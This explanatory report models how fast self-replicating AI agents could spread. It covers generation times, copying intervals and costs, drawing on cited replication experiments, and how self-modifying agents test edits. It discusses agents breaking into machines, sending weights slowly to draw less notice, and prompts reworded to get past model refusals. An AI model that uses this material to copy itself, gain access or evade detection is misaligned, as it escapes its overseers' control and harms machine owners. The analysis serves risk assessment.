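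Regular copying gives a longer doubling time and older parents than random copying at the same average rate. If each agent makes its first copy at exactly one day old and another every day after that, the population doubles once a day. At each round of copying, half of the parents are one day old, a quarter are two days old, an eighth are three days old, and so on, so their mean age is two days. If agents instead copy themselves at random, averaging one copy a day with no initial delay, the doubling time is 0.69 days and the mean age of parents is one day, because some agents copy themselves within an hour or two of starting.

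A copying interval runs from the parent agent's own start to the making of a copy, so it differs from the gap between successive copies. If an agent makes a copy every day, the gaps are all one day, but the copying intervals are one day, two days, three days and so on. If a log records only the gaps, generations will look shorter than they are.

### When compute runs out

Exponential growth lasts only while there are free machines. After that, a new copy can start only when another agent stops, so births equal deaths and R0 is 1. The population then has no doubling time, but generations still pass.

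*Emergent multicellular life cycles in filamentous bacteria owing to density-dependent population dynamics* (Rossetti, Filippini and colleagues, 2011) simulates bacteria that grow in chains and become less likely to divide and more likely to die as the population approaches such a ceiling. At the ceiling the two rates are equal, and the paper calls their shared value the turnover rate. Turnover rates from 0.001 to 0.9 per step all produced the same growth curve, although the generation time at the ceiling was far longer when turnover was low. Turnover therefore could not be estimated from the number of cells, though the lengths of the chains gave some indication of it.

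If rates do not depend on age once the population reaches its ceiling, the generation time is one divided by the turnover rate. Suppose the agents with b = 1 and d = 0.1 fill all 1,000 machines available to them. The turnover rate then depends on whether a new copy can displace an agent that is already running.

When a population reaches its limit of 1,000 agents, its generation time depends on whether new copies can displace old ones. If they cannot, most attempts to copy fail, and successful copying drops to 0.1 per agent per day to match the shutdown rate. About 100 new agents start each day, and the generation time rises from 1 day to 10. If new copies do displace old ones, as in Avida, the shutdown rate rises to match the copying rate instead. About 1,000 new agents start each day, and the generation time stays at 1 day. The population stays at 1,000 in both cases, but a month contains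 three generations in the first case and thirty in the second.

### Counting the parent as new

Raising the parent's generation number along with the offspring's doubled the average in the four-agent lineage. It also doubles the average whenever agents copy themselves at random at a constant rate.

Mathematicians call this kind of growth, without deaths, a Yule process. In *A random recursive tree model with doubling events* (2025), each member of the population remains and adds new members at random times. In *Parking on the Random Recursive Tree* (2025), each particle lives for a random time, then dies and leaves two new ones. The population grows in the same way in both descriptions because each event adds one member.

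The number of generations depends on whether only the copy counts as new after a copying event, or both the copy and the parent do. If copying is random and happens at a constant rate, the line of descent from the first agent to a living one is equally likely to pass through the parent or the new copy at each copying event. Half of these events therefore start a generation if only the copy counts as new, and all of them do if both count. After ten days at one copy per agent per day, the population would average about 22,000 agents. The typical agent would be in generation 10 if only copies count as new, giving a generation time of one day, or in generation 20 if both count, giving half a day.

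A setup delay raises the factor above two. The parent can copy again immediately while the new agent is still setting up, so the parent tends to leave more descendants, and lines of descent pass through the parent more often than through the new agent. If setup takes one hour and an agent then makes one copy an hour, counting both agents as new after each copying event gives about 2.8 times as many generations as counting only the copy as new.

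### The deepest chain and the average one

When researchers report how far a lineage got, they tend to give its greatest depth, the number of copies in the longest line of descent. This overstates how many generations separate a typical agent from the first one.

If agents copy themselves at random at rate b and none are shut down, the expected number of agents in generation k after time t is (bt)^k/k!. Their average generation is therefore bt, the elapsed time divided by the mean age of parents. The deepest chain has more generations than this average because a large population contains many lines of descent, and in a few of them agent after agent copied itself early by chance.

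The resulting family tree grows by attaching each newcomer to an existing member chosen uniformly at random. *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) describes it as "short and fat". In *A random recursive tree model with doubling events*, the tree's greatest depth divided by the natural logarithm of the population size tends to e, about 2.72, as the population grows. The average depth is close to the logarithm itself, so in a very large population the deepest chain is about 2.7 times as long as the average one. Dividing the elapsed time by the greatest depth would therefore give a generation time little more than a third of its real value.

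The gap between average and greatest depth is narrower in smaller trees. A random tree of 1,000 agents has an average depth of about 6.5 and a greatest depth of roughly 14. With 33 agents, one for each machine in Guan and colleagues' experiment, the figures would be about 3 and 6. Their deepest lineage reached seven generations, which is close to what random copying would produce in a tree of that size. Most agents in such a tree would be only two to four copies from the first agent.

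Depth also depends on whether the parent keeps its generation number after copying or both agents count as new. *Oscillations in the height of the Yule tree* (2014) studies the case where both count as new, and tracks the lowest and highest generations among living members. If the parent keeps its number, the lowest generation is zero for as long as the first agent runs. Reporting the average depth along with both extremes avoids most of these difficulties.

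### Young and bursty populations

The formulas based on the mean age of parents and on the growth rate assume a stable age structure, in which the share of agents at each age no longer changes. A population reaches this state if its birth and shutdown rates stay constant for long enough. A lineage that began last week from one agent may not have reached it yet, and one that has just spread to a hundred free machines has unusually many agents of the same age.

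Suppose that 100 agents start at the same moment. Each spends an hour on setup and then makes one copy an hour at random, and nobody shuts any of them down. The expected course is:

| | Agents at the end of the hour | Growth factor for the hour | Mean age of parents in that hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hour | 100 | 1.00 | No copies yet |
| Second hour | 200 | 2.00 | 1.5 hours |
| Third hour | 350 | 1.75 | 2.1 hours |
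| Fourth hour | 617 | 1.76 | 2.4 hours |
| Long run | Still growing | 1.76 | 2.8 hours |

Growth is close to its long-run rate by the third hour, but the mean age of parents is still too low in the fourth because no agent is old enough to raise it. A steady growth rate is therefore weak evidence that the generation time has settled. The first hour is misleading in the other direction because it shows no growth. *Life-History Traits of the Model Organism Pristionchus pacificus*, a study of a roundworm, similarly notes that a synchronised population starts to double only once its members have begun to reproduce. If agents copied themselves exactly on the hour, the bursts of copying would never fade.

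Even in an established population, the estimated generation time depends on when researchers collect the data. Jonasson and colleagues calculated that the mean age of ringed seal parents was between 14 and 22 years, depending on whether the birth and survival rates came from a period of growth or decline.

Some newer methods relax the assumption. *Generalization of Powell's results to population out of steady state* (2022) links the growth rate at a given moment to the ages of the cells dividing then, without requiring a steady state. *Generation Time in Changing Environments* extends Bienvenu and Legendre's approach to populations whose environment varies at random. This extension could suit agents whose supply of free machines rises and falls, but it would be hard to apply to a lineage that has been through only one burst, because the frequency of such bursts would still be unknown.

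Without a stable age structure, a full record is more useful than any single average. It should give each agent's parent, start time and stop time, and include agents that never made a copy. The mean age of parents is still worth reporting, with the dates it covers and the number of copies it is based on. *PedXylo*, a program for analysing animal pedigrees, reports this mean both for all births and for only those offspring that later became parents. Its documentation warns that recent cohorts may not have finished reproducing. In the four-agent lineage, the mean over all births is three days. The second mean is two days, because B is the only copy that made another.

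A full record also allows a direct estimate of the rates. By day 10 the four agents had run for 10, 8, 5 and 6 days, 29 agent-days in all, and had made three copies. If copying was random at a constant rate, that rate was about 0.10 copies per agent-day, and the mean age of parents would in time approach 9.7 days, more than triple the three days in the record. The three-day figure leaves out the time agents ran without making a copy. Neither figure is precise, because both rest on only three copies. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run value runs from about 3 to 47 days. Because no agent had stopped by day 10, the record gives no upper limit on the cohort generation time.

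## How long it takes and what it costs to start a new copy

The four-agent example used invented copying intervals of two to five days. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give real figures. Agents in one test made working copies in under an hour each, while estimates for cheap home devices reach six days. Most of the difference comes from how easily the agent could get a machine, how fast its model ran and how often it failed.

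### Five stages of copying

An agent has to get through five stages before it has a copy:

1. It obtains a machine, by renting one, using one that somebody has given it, or breaking into one.
2. It moves the weights there, or has the new machine download them.
3. It installs its scaffold and the software that runs the model.
4. It loads the model into memory.
5. It confirms that the model responds, and starts the new agent.

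The copying interval is the time these stages take, plus the time lost to failed attempts and any time the agent spends on other things first.

Loading is usually quick. A 119 GB model takes about a minute to load from a disk that reads 2 GB a second. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory, and the first answer came 3.5 seconds after the software started. That model could hardly have copied itself, though. It passed six of eight simple checks, and when Saxton asked for a garage light not on its list of devices, it tried to switch the light on instead of refusing. A version with 4 billion parameters needed more memory than the computer had free.

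Installation is harder to predict because the agent has to work out what the new machine needs, run commands, read the errors and try again. The model has to write each instruction before the agent can carry it out, so a slow model slows installation even if the network is fast.

### Moving the weights

Transfer time is the file size divided by the connection's bandwidth. File sizes are normally given in bytes and bandwidth in bits per second, so the calculation first multiplies the file size by eight. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest model that Air and colleagues used, come to about 119 GB, or 952 gigabits. At 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), they take about 952 seconds to transfer.

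| Weights | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saxton's 1-billion-parameter model | 0.77 GB | 6 seconds | 1 minute |
| Qwen3.6-27B, at two bytes per parameter | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| GLM-5.2 | Over 1,000 GB | Over 2.2 hours | Over 22 hours |

These are minimum times, since a transfer rarely uses a line's full capacity. The slower end of the connection limits the speed, and home connections often upload more slowly than they download. At an upload speed of 20 Mbit/s, the 119 GB file would take 13 hours to send.

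If the new machine downloads the weights from a public repository, the parent's upload speed doesn't matter. This makes a larger difference when a parent sets up several copies at once, because they would otherwise have to share its connection.

### Three copies in under three hours

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Their intercontinental chain of three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives an average of about 50 minutes per successful copy.

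These times were short partly because the targets were easy, the agents knew each target's address, and every target had a suitable GPU. In most runs outside the chain, the parent and offspring were also containers on the same server, so weights copied from the parent never crossed the internet. Moving 119 GB over the internet in an hour would require a connection of at least 264 Mbit/s, and the other stages would take additional time.

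The chain ran between data centres, but with the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. At 1 Gbit/s, transferring its weights would take four to seven minutes, depending on whether each parameter is stored in one byte or two. Most of the 54 minutes were therefore probably spent getting into the machine and installing software. Doubling the bandwidth would have saved only a few minutes per copy.

The main experiment shows where agents failed. The table counts runs against the first target, except those in which the model refused the task. The GPT and Claude models installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

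| Model doing the copying | Controlled the machine | Moved the weights | Started the model software | Got a reply from the new model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B failed in most of its runs before the weights arrived, often because it never started the second agent that was supposed to do the copying. It succeeded in every run where it moved the weights. GPT-5 moved the weights in 20 runs but never got the software running. Opus 4.5 usually started the software but rarely got a reply.

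Air and colleagues report that, after the second agent started, most failures occurred because either the agent ran out of room in its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or the transfer timed out. Large weights can therefore lengthen the interval both because they take longer to move and because the transfer is more likely to fail.

### How failed attempts lengthen the interval

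The 54-minute average covers only copies that worked. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and that the agent tries again after every failure. It will fail (1 − p)/p times on average before its first success, so:

mean time to first copy = time for a success + time per failure × (1 − p)/p

If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, the average time to make a working copy is the time per attempt divided by the success rate. Qwen3.6-27B succeeds in 33% of attempts, so an agent fails twice on average before it succeeds. At 54 minutes per attempt, a working copy takes an average of 162 minutes.

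The population's doubling time rises by less, because some agents succeed early and their copies start making attempts too. If all agents attempt to copy themselves at the same time, the population grows by a factor of 1 + p each round, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds.

| Success rate per attempt | Where the rate comes from | Mean time to first copy | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
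| 100% | Hypothetical | 54 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 81% | Opus 4.6, installing Qwen weights | 67 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B | 2.7 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first copy in a chain | 4.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 6% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third copy in a chain | 14 hours | 10 hours |

The 81% row assumes that the copies are as capable as Opus 4.6, whereas in the experiment they were weaker Qwen models.

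Air and colleagues also built a simulator in which the user sets the number of targets, the network speed, the success rate and the duration. The effect of the success rate can be estimated by hand. With unlimited targets, no failures and 54 minutes per copy, one agent would become about 10,000 in 12 hours. At a success rate of 33%, it would become about 46.

The time a completed chain takes is a poor estimate of the average. If each copy had a one-in-three chance of succeeding, three in a row would succeed on the first try in about one chain in 27, so a lineage would normally take longer to get that far.

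These estimates could be too high if failures are quicker than successes. If each failure took 27 minutes, the 33% row would fall from 162 minutes to 108. The estimates could also be too low, because repeated attempts may not be independent. An agent whose weights do not fit on the disk will fail again on any similar machine until it changes something.

The success rates also leave out refusals. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 runs against the first target and 327 of 421 at the third link of the chain. A refusal probably takes little time, but an agent that refuses every time has no offspring. The researchers tried 22 versions of the prompt and found that rewording it could often get around a refusal. Copies would inherit the prompt, so prompts that the model accepts would tend to spread.

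Agents succeed more often when they don't have to break into anything. In Pan and colleagues' 2025 experiment, which gave the agent direct access to the target, Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of trials, as Air and colleagues note. The later tests used a different model and scaffold, so access may not explain the whole gap between 70% and 33%.

RepliBench tests the stages separately. Black and colleagues found that leading models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, such as by navigating a cloud provider's controls, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and stay there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. If attempts are independent, a 7% chance of success on each one is enough for a 50% chance that at least one of ten succeeds, and at that rate a success takes about 15 attempts on average.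 Some of the outside services, such as payment processors, were simulated, and a model that succeeded at every task separately might still be unable to do them all in sequence.

### A week on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues gave their agent a harder search, because it started with no knowledge of the network and the machines ran many different operating systems. Over the 15 week-long runs, the agent copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines.

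Over seven days (168 hours), the deepest chain reached an average depth of 5.1 copies, or about 33 hours per generation. Counting the first agent, the population grew from 1 to 21.4, which is 4.4 doublings of about 38 hours each.

A small network distorts both figures. A figure based on the deepest chain is too short for a typical agent. But the 168 hours also include the later part of the week, when the few free machines left were the hardest to get into, so a chain that stopped growing on day five still has two idle days counted in its average.

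A more basic problem with the doubling time is that the population didn't double at a steady pace. Guan and colleagues describe growth as linear at first and slower later. In linear growth each doubling takes longer than the one before, so 38 hours is an average of shorter early doublings and longer later ones.

Dividing the agents' total running time by the number of copies gives a more useful estimate here. If the population rose in a straight line from 1 to 21.4, the agents ran for about 1,900 hours in total and made 20.4 copies, or one copy per 92 agent-hours (nearly four days). Growth slowed during the week, so the true running time was probably higher and the rate of copying lower. The shortage of free machines again accounts for much of this slowness, and the interval might have been shorter on a larger network.

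The agents also had several advantages:

- On top of the planted weaknesses, no machine ran software to detect attacks.
- Ready-made tools did much of the installation. With them, the agent installed a working copy on 88% of the machines it had gained control of.
- A shared pool of GPUs ran the model for every agent, so a new copy did not have to install the weights. The researchers say this may have made the times optimistic.

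Even with the third advantage, not having to transfer weights, these agents took far longer per copy than those in Palisade's chain. A single attempt to take control of a machine succeeded 44% of the time, so failed attempts explain only part of the gap. Finding suitable machines and getting into them seems to have taken most of the time.

In a separate test with GPUs attached to the machines, the agent installed and started its own model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). If a lineage had to do this for every copy, and nothing else changed, the lower success rate would lengthen the interval by about a quarter.

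### Slow models on cheap devices

For a report for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman linked 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran one model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a 20-word sentence would take about a minute.

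Anthropic used the number of tokens each model had needed in the setup experiments to estimate how long an agent at that speed would take to get a model running on a new device. The estimates were 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. At 0.39 tokens a second, the Gemma range corresponds to about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. A GPU that produced 50 tokens a second would do the same work in 33 to 70 minutes, close to the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues reported for a whole replication. The slowness of the TV boxes can therefore explain most of the difference between an hour and several days.

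Anthropic expects infections to double over days rather than minutes, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. The setup times alone would make doubling this slow, because an agent that works on one copy at a time and needs 28 to 150 hours for each can't double its numbers faster than once every 1.2 to 6.3 days. Finding devices, moving weights and recovering from failures would add more time. The 15 boxes shared a local network, and boxes scattered across the internet would run one model considerably more slowly.

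Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 agent-years. That is the total work, which the copies would share as their number grew. If the population doubled every 28 hours, it would pass two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. This time is a lower limit because it assumes that every attempt succeeds and that a suitable device is always available.

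Anthropic tested spreading from device to device on eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. According to Saxton, the researchers treat these results as an upper bound because the devices had no password protection.

The test also gives no copying interval for GLM-5.2, because GLM-5.2 never copied itself. It has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server, installing a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. None of the other open-weight models could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

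### Agents that rent their models

An agent that reaches its model through an API has much less to copy. *Personality self-replicators* describes a hypothetical agent, BobClaw, whose owner tells it to copy itself. BobClaw rents a small server through its owner's account, downloads the public code of its scaffold, copies over the text files that define its personality and starts the new agent.

If the scaffold and files came to 100 MB, copying them at 100 Mbit/s would take eight seconds. The new server needs no GPU and has no model to load. Most of the interval would then be spent renting and setting up the server, which could take minutes.

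An API-dependent lineage could therefore have the shortest copying interval, but each copy would still need an account to pay for the server and each use of the model. A parent and offspring that use the same account share its spending limit.

### Paying for the next machine

In May 2026, Air and colleagues estimated that one A100, a data-centre GPU, rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Two of the newer H100s, which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs, cost $5 to $8 an hour. At those rates, the four machines in the intercontinental chain would have cost roughly $15 to $27 for the 2 hours 41 minutes.

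Failed attempts increase both the time and the cost of making a copy. An agent with a 33% success rate needs 2.7 hours on average to make its first copy, which costs about $3 to $5 on an A100. An agent with a 19% success rate, running on two H100s, needs 4.7 hours on average and about $24 to $38. These costs are small for a company, but an agent without a backer has to earn the money itself.

Suppose an agent rents an A100 at $1.50 an hour and has to pay for each day in advance. Starting a copy on a second machine then costs $36. If the agent earns $2 an hour, it has $0.50 an hour left after its own rent and needs 72 hours to save the $36. The copy starts with one day's rent paid and no savings, so it also needs 72 hours to save enough to start another copy. Setup adds 2.7 hours at a 33% success rate, assuming the rent already paid covers the retries, so the interval between generations is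 about 75 hours.

In general:

copying interval = starting cost ÷ hourly surplus + setup time

The surplus affects the interval more than the setup time does. Eliminating setup time would shorten the interval by less than 4%, but if earnings fell from $2 to $1.75 an hour, saving for a copy would take six days. At $1.60 it would take 15 days. At $1.50, which is 25% below $2, the agent could pay its own rent but never afford a copy, so the lineage would stop growing.

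None of the copying experiments required an agent to earn the money for its rent, so the earnings figure of $2 an hour is an assumption. Competition might push earnings down as the lineage grows, since each copy offers the same skills as its parent. An agent could pay less rent by running a smaller model on a cheaper machine, but the smaller model might earn less and fail more often.

A lineage that spreads by breaking into machines pays no rent for them, and Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost of each additional machine at zero. Searching and failed attempts still take time, and the machines' owners can shut the lineage down.

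### Why the tests may be too fast

Critics of these experiments argue that planted weaknesses and known targets make copying look much faster than it would be outside the laboratory. Air and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They gave the agent each target's address, and they think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is likely to be finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into. Only a small share of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs.

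Experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. An agent could send the files slowly to attract less attention, but this would lengthen the interval. At 10 Mbit/s, sending 119 GB takes 26 hours.

Air and colleagues reply that companies can be slow to notice intruders, with a median detection time of 10 days in one industry report, and that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models. But detection mostly affects how long an agent survives, and would lengthen the interval only if it interrupted copying or forced agents to work more slowly.

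Success rates have risen quickly. On the same target, the rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 81% with Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4 in seven months. At 54 minutes per attempt, the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 would cut the mean time to a first copy from about 16 hours to 67 minutes.

Most of that gain can't be repeated, because Opus 4.6 would save only another 13 minutes per copy if it never failed. The improvement was also measured on one easy target, so it is weak evidence of how long an agent would search for a target that nobody had prepared. Better models may well search faster too. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, faulty code caused about two thirds of the failures to take control of a machine, and newer models write more reliable code. But better models wouldn't increase the number of servers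 with free GPUs.

Anthropic projected from past progress that a small model, of about 30 billion parameters, could manage the whole sequence by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. This would allow copying on less expensive hardware, but a model running at 0.39 tokens a second would still need days to set up each copy.

### A range for the copying interval

For an agent that runs its own weights, the estimates support a low value of about an hour, a central value of about three days and a high value of about 19 days.

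| | Copying interval | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 hour | Prepared GPU machines are always available, connections are fast, the first attempt succeeds and the agent pays nothing |
| Central | 3 days | The agent earns $2 an hour, pays $1.50 an hour in rent a day in advance, and succeeds in one attempt out of three |
| High | 19 days | The agent runs a slow model on cheap devices, needs 150 hours per attempt and succeeds in one attempt out of three |

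The low value is the best supported because researchers timed it directly, but a lineage would rarely find the same conditions outside a test. The central value depends heavily on an assumed income, though it gets some support from Guan and colleagues' experiment, where each copy took 92 agent-hours. Agents in that experiment paid no rent but had to break into machines themselves. Their network was easier to attack than most, which makes the 92-hour figure too low, but it also ran short of free machines, which makes the figure too high.

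The high value combines Anthropic's longest setup estimate with the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B on a much faster machine. It excludes the time to find devices, and an agent could easily take longer. An agent that never earns more than its rent, or never finds a second machine, has no copying interval.

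## Changing prompts and scaffolds: why testing takes longer than writing

An agent that never finds a second machine can still rewrite its own prompt and scaffold. At 50 tokens a second, writing a 1,000-token prompt takes 20 seconds. At 0.39 tokens a second, the speed of Anthropic's linked TV boxes, it would take about 43 minutes. Testing whether the new prompt is better usually takes much longer than writing it, because an agent that succeeds only some of the time has to make many attempts before a difference shows.

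Adoption follows writing and testing, and is usually the shortest part of the editing cycle. The agent replaces a text or code file and restarts its scaffold, and the weights can stay in memory.

### How many trials a comparison takes

Suppose an agent copies itself successfully in 33% of attempts, as Qwen3.6-27B did, and writes a new scaffold that would raise the rate to 40%. If it tried each version ten times, the old scaffold would do at least as well as the new one nearly half the time by chance.

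The standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of trials that each version needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits to 5% the risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). The term in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, an improvement half as large needs about four times as many trials.

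| Old rate | New rate | Trials per version | Machine-hours per version, at 54 minutes a trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | 36% | 3,900 | 3,500 |
| 33% | 40% | 740 | 665 |
| 33% | 50% | 130 | 115 |
| 33% | 60% | 50 | 45 |

The 54 minutes are the average time per copy in Palisade's chain. An agent needs fewer trials if it has a long record of the old version's results. If it knew the old rate was exactly 33%, it could detect a rise to 40% with about 360 trials of the new version and none of the old. Giving both versions the same tasks also helps, since neither gets an easier set.

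### What parallel testing saves

On one machine, 740 trials would take nearly four weeks. A hundred machines could finish them in about seven hours, and 740 machines in 54 minutes. Any further machines would be idle, because the agent can't split a single trial between them.

At $1 to $2 an hour for an A100, and assuming one machine per trial, testing the new version costs about $665 to $1,330, regardless of how many machines share the work. The agent in the earlier rent example, which has $0.50 an hour left after paying for its own machine, would need about eight weeks to save $665, so money would limit its pace of editing more than time would.

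A lineage could spread the cost of testing over many agents. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends separating the cost of finding an update from the cost of running the updated agent, and dividing the first by the number of times the update is used. A $1,000 test would then cost $1 per agent if a thousand agents end up with the edit. But one agent has to pay for the test first, or many agents have to pool their results.

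### What self-modifying systems spend on tests

Several research groups have built agents that rewrite their own code or prompts, and their budgets give some idea of how much goes on testing. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. A separate model reads the logs of the parent's failures and suggests one improvement, which the parent writes into its own code, leaving the underlying language model unchanged.

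Each new agent then has to fix real software bugs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. It gets 10 tasks at first, and another 50 if it can still edit code. An agent that solves more than 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two gets 140 more. Over 80 rounds the best score rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues don't divide that bill between writing and testing, but they put the cost of a 60-task test at $350, or about $6 a task. If writing each of the 80 edits cost as much as testing ten tasks, the writing would total about $4,700, and testing would account for almost 80% of the bill. If each edit cost only as much as testing one task, testing would account for 98%. Running the 60-task test on all 80 agents would have cost $28,000, more than the whole run, so the 10-task screen must have saved a good deal of money.

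Producing 80 agents in two weeks works out to one every 4.2 hours. Two rounds ran at a time, so each took about 8.4 hours.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) changed how tests are shared out among agents. At each step, its system (HGM) either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on one more task. Its rule keeps the number of agents near the number of tests raised to the power 0.6. For 800 tests, that gives about 55 agents with about 15 tests each, so about 94% of the steps are tests. HGM raised the score on a 60-task benchmark from 40% to 56.7%, while DGM reached 53.3% with the same number of tests. HGM used 517 CPU-hours and DGM 1,231. CPU-hours count reserved processor time, so neither figure is elapsed time.

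GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) changes only prompts. It runs the current prompt on three tasks, shows a model what went wrong, and gets a revised prompt back. If the revision scores higher on the same three tasks, GEPA runs it on a full validation set, which had 300 examples in three of the six benchmarks. On those three benchmarks, each accepted prompt is written once and takes 306 trials. Agrawal and colleagues report that validation used most of the budget, which ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 trials per benchmark with Qwen3 8B. With GPT-4.1 mini, all six benchmarks together cost $86, and the average score rose from 53% to 65%.

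These systems used different models and tasks, so their totals are hard to compare. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reran DGM and HGM from the same starting agent with the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also tested a new system, ELITE, which adopts edits without trying them on any task. All three started at 60% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems.

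| System | Edits written | Task tests | Hours | Cost | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGM | about 25 | 810 | 43.2 | $45 | 86.7% |
| HGM | about 59 | 800 | 15.7 | $30 | 88.3% |
| ELITE | about 80 | 0 | 4.9 | $8 | 85.6% |

The numbers of edits are calculated from the hourly rates that Ren and colleagues report. ELITE spent about 10 cents and 3.7 minutes per edit, including the time to compare and combine edits. If the other two systems spent about the same amounts per edit, testing took roughly 94% of DGM's money and 96% of its time, and about 80% of HGM's money and 77% of its time. The time shares are rougher than the cost shares because the systems may have run different amounts of work in parallel.

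Testing has also become much cheaper. DGM's 2025 tests cost about $6 a task, while its whole 2026 run cost less than 6 cents per task test, including writing. At that price, 60 tests cost a little over $3, which the agent with $0.50 an hour to spare could save in about seven hours. But 60 trials per version can still reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points at success rates like those in the copying example.

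### Stopping tests early

An agent can avoid most trials by dropping bad versions early, as DGM does with its 10-task screen and HGM does by testing one task at a time. But it may also drop good versions that do poorly on their first tasks.

GEPA's three-task screen illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose again that the old version succeeds 33% of the time and the new one 40%, and that results are independent. The new version would score strictly higher over three trials only 41% of the time, so the screen would reject most edits of this kind. If the rates were reversed, the new version would still pass 27% of the time, despite being worse. The full validation set should then catch many of the bad edits that pass, but it never tests the good edits that the screen rejected.

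An agent that stops a test early in favour of a new version risks the opposite mistake of adopting an edit that doesn't help. If it checks its results at ten evenly spaced points and adopts the edit as soon as the difference looks significant, its risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Statisticians avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks.

An agent that tests many edits is also more likely to mistake a useless one for an improvement. In a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, half of the false alarms favour the new version, so a useless edit has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement. Over 20 useless edits, the chance that at least one looks like an improvement is about 40%.

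### Cheap tasks and model judges

Another way to shorten tests is to use tasks quicker than the real one. A self-copying agent might practise on a container on its own server instead of searching the internet for a machine. The results would depend on how closely the practice resembles the real task. If every practice machine had plenty of free space, for example, agent B's disk check would only add a step, and a careful agent would drop it after seeing no benefit in tests.

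In the 2026 comparison, edits chosen for their results on SWE-bench Pro did little to improve the agents' scores on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 64%, DGM's final agent 63.3% and HGM's 65.3%. ELITE chose its edits without using Pro results, and its agent scored 73.3%.

Selection by benchmark worked better in earlier experiments. The agent that DGM evolved on SWE-bench in 2025 scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the agent it started from. HGM's best agent also outscored its ancestor on unseen bug fixes, by 40.1% to 34.8%. The 2025 DGM agent started with only two simple tools, so it may have had more room for general improvements.

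*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) bases half of each version's score on benchmark success and a quarter each on running time and cost. A version that solves slightly fewer tasks can win if it is fast and cheap enough. That may be sensible for an agent that pays rent, but somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice affects which edits are kept.

The quickest test is to ask a language model which version looks better, since this takes one call instead of hundreds of trials. Ren and colleagues tried it as a variant of ELITE, in which a model compared seven new agents in pairs and the system kept the winner. The resulting agent scored 85% on Pro and 72% on Verified, but its Polyglot score fell from the initial 64% to 46%. A simpler variant, in which a model just picked one of the seven, stayed at 64% on Polyglot. Each variant had only one run, so the drop may be partly due to chance.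 But a judge that reads code without running it can easily miss a fault that shows up only on other kinds of task, and if the same model wrote the edit, it may overlook the fault both when writing and when judging.

### Results that nobody can hurry

Some edits are meant to help a copy last longer. Testing whether a copy survives a month takes a month, no matter how many machines the agent has.

Such a test is also expensive. Distinguishing a 60% survival rate from a 50% one takes about 385 copies of each version. At $1.50 an hour per copy, the rent for running 385 copies for 30 days would be up to about $416,000.

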